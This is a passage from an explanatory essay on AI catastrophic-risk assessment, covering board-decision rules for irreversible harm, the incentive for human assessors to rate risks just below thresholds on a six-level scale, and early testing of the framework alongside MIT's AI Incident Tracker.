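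A rule requiring a board decision involves less arithmetic. The risk team would send the board every credible route to irreversible harm, with a probability range and the reasons for it. The board would have to accept the risk openly, pay to reduce it or stop the project. The rule would apply whether the scenario scored 5 or 25 on the company's matrix, so a low likelihood rating couldn't keep extinction off the agenda.

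The rule would need a minimum probability, since otherwise every speculative scenario would reach the board. A minimum of one in 100 million a year, for example, would exclude extinction risks with fewer than 83 expected deaths a year. Directors would be judging a risk that falls almost entirely on people outside the company, while the company keeps the profits, so an outside regulator would be a better final judge, with the board's decision as a first step.

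### Ratings just below the line

Any risk level that triggers a burdensome response gives assessors a reason to rate a risk just below it. Suppose a company halts a release at risk level 8 on the six-level framework but only adds monitoring at level 7. A 0.5% chance of 500 million deaths is at level 8. If the assessor lowers the estimated death toll to 450 million, the risk drops to level 7 and the release goes ahead. On a scale with one band for everything above 1,000 deaths, that change would make no difference.

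A longer scale therefore gives people more boundaries to argue over. Luttenton and colleagues found that executives already negotiate their ratings on ordinary heat maps. People would have less incentive to argue over each boundary if the required precautions increased gradually from level to level instead of jumping from monitoring to a complete halt.

Wisakanto and colleagues consider it crucial that assessors are honest and have no conflicting incentives. Their framework requires assessors to record the reasons for each estimate, so an auditor could ask why they put the toll at 450 million. When members of a team still disagree after discussing their assumptions, the framework uses the highest well-justified estimate. This rule makes it harder for one person to play down a risk. It also raises ratings as teams grow, because a larger team is more likely to include someone with an unusually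 high estimate.

A separate class for irreversible harm gives developers a stronger incentive to call a harm reversible, since one yes-or-no answer determines whether the special rule applies. A developer could claim that a few thousand survivors would eventually rebuild civilisation. It would help to count an outcome as irreversible unless the developer could show that recovery was likely.

### Use and testing so far

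The six-level framework comes with a spreadsheet that guides assessors through each step. *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool*, the project's page about the spreadsheet, lists two early "alpha" releases, from October and November 2024, and plans for a detailed case study of an AI model. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework's design and praised the way it breaks scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Their review did not test whether two teams would give the same hazard the same rating. No major AI developer appears to have published an assessment that uses the six levels.

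MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already rates AI incidents on a five-level scale, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". It uses a language model to read reports of each incident in a public database and rate the harm in 13 categories, including psychological harm. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses diffuse harms such as the gradual loss of jobs.

The same incidents could provide a first test of the longer scale. Several teams could rate the harm in each incident report on both scales, and researchers could measure how often the teams agreed. The test would cover only the lower levels, since no AI incident has killed millions of people. For the upper levels, the teams could rate written scenarios, which would show whether they agreed with one another but not whether their ratings were right.
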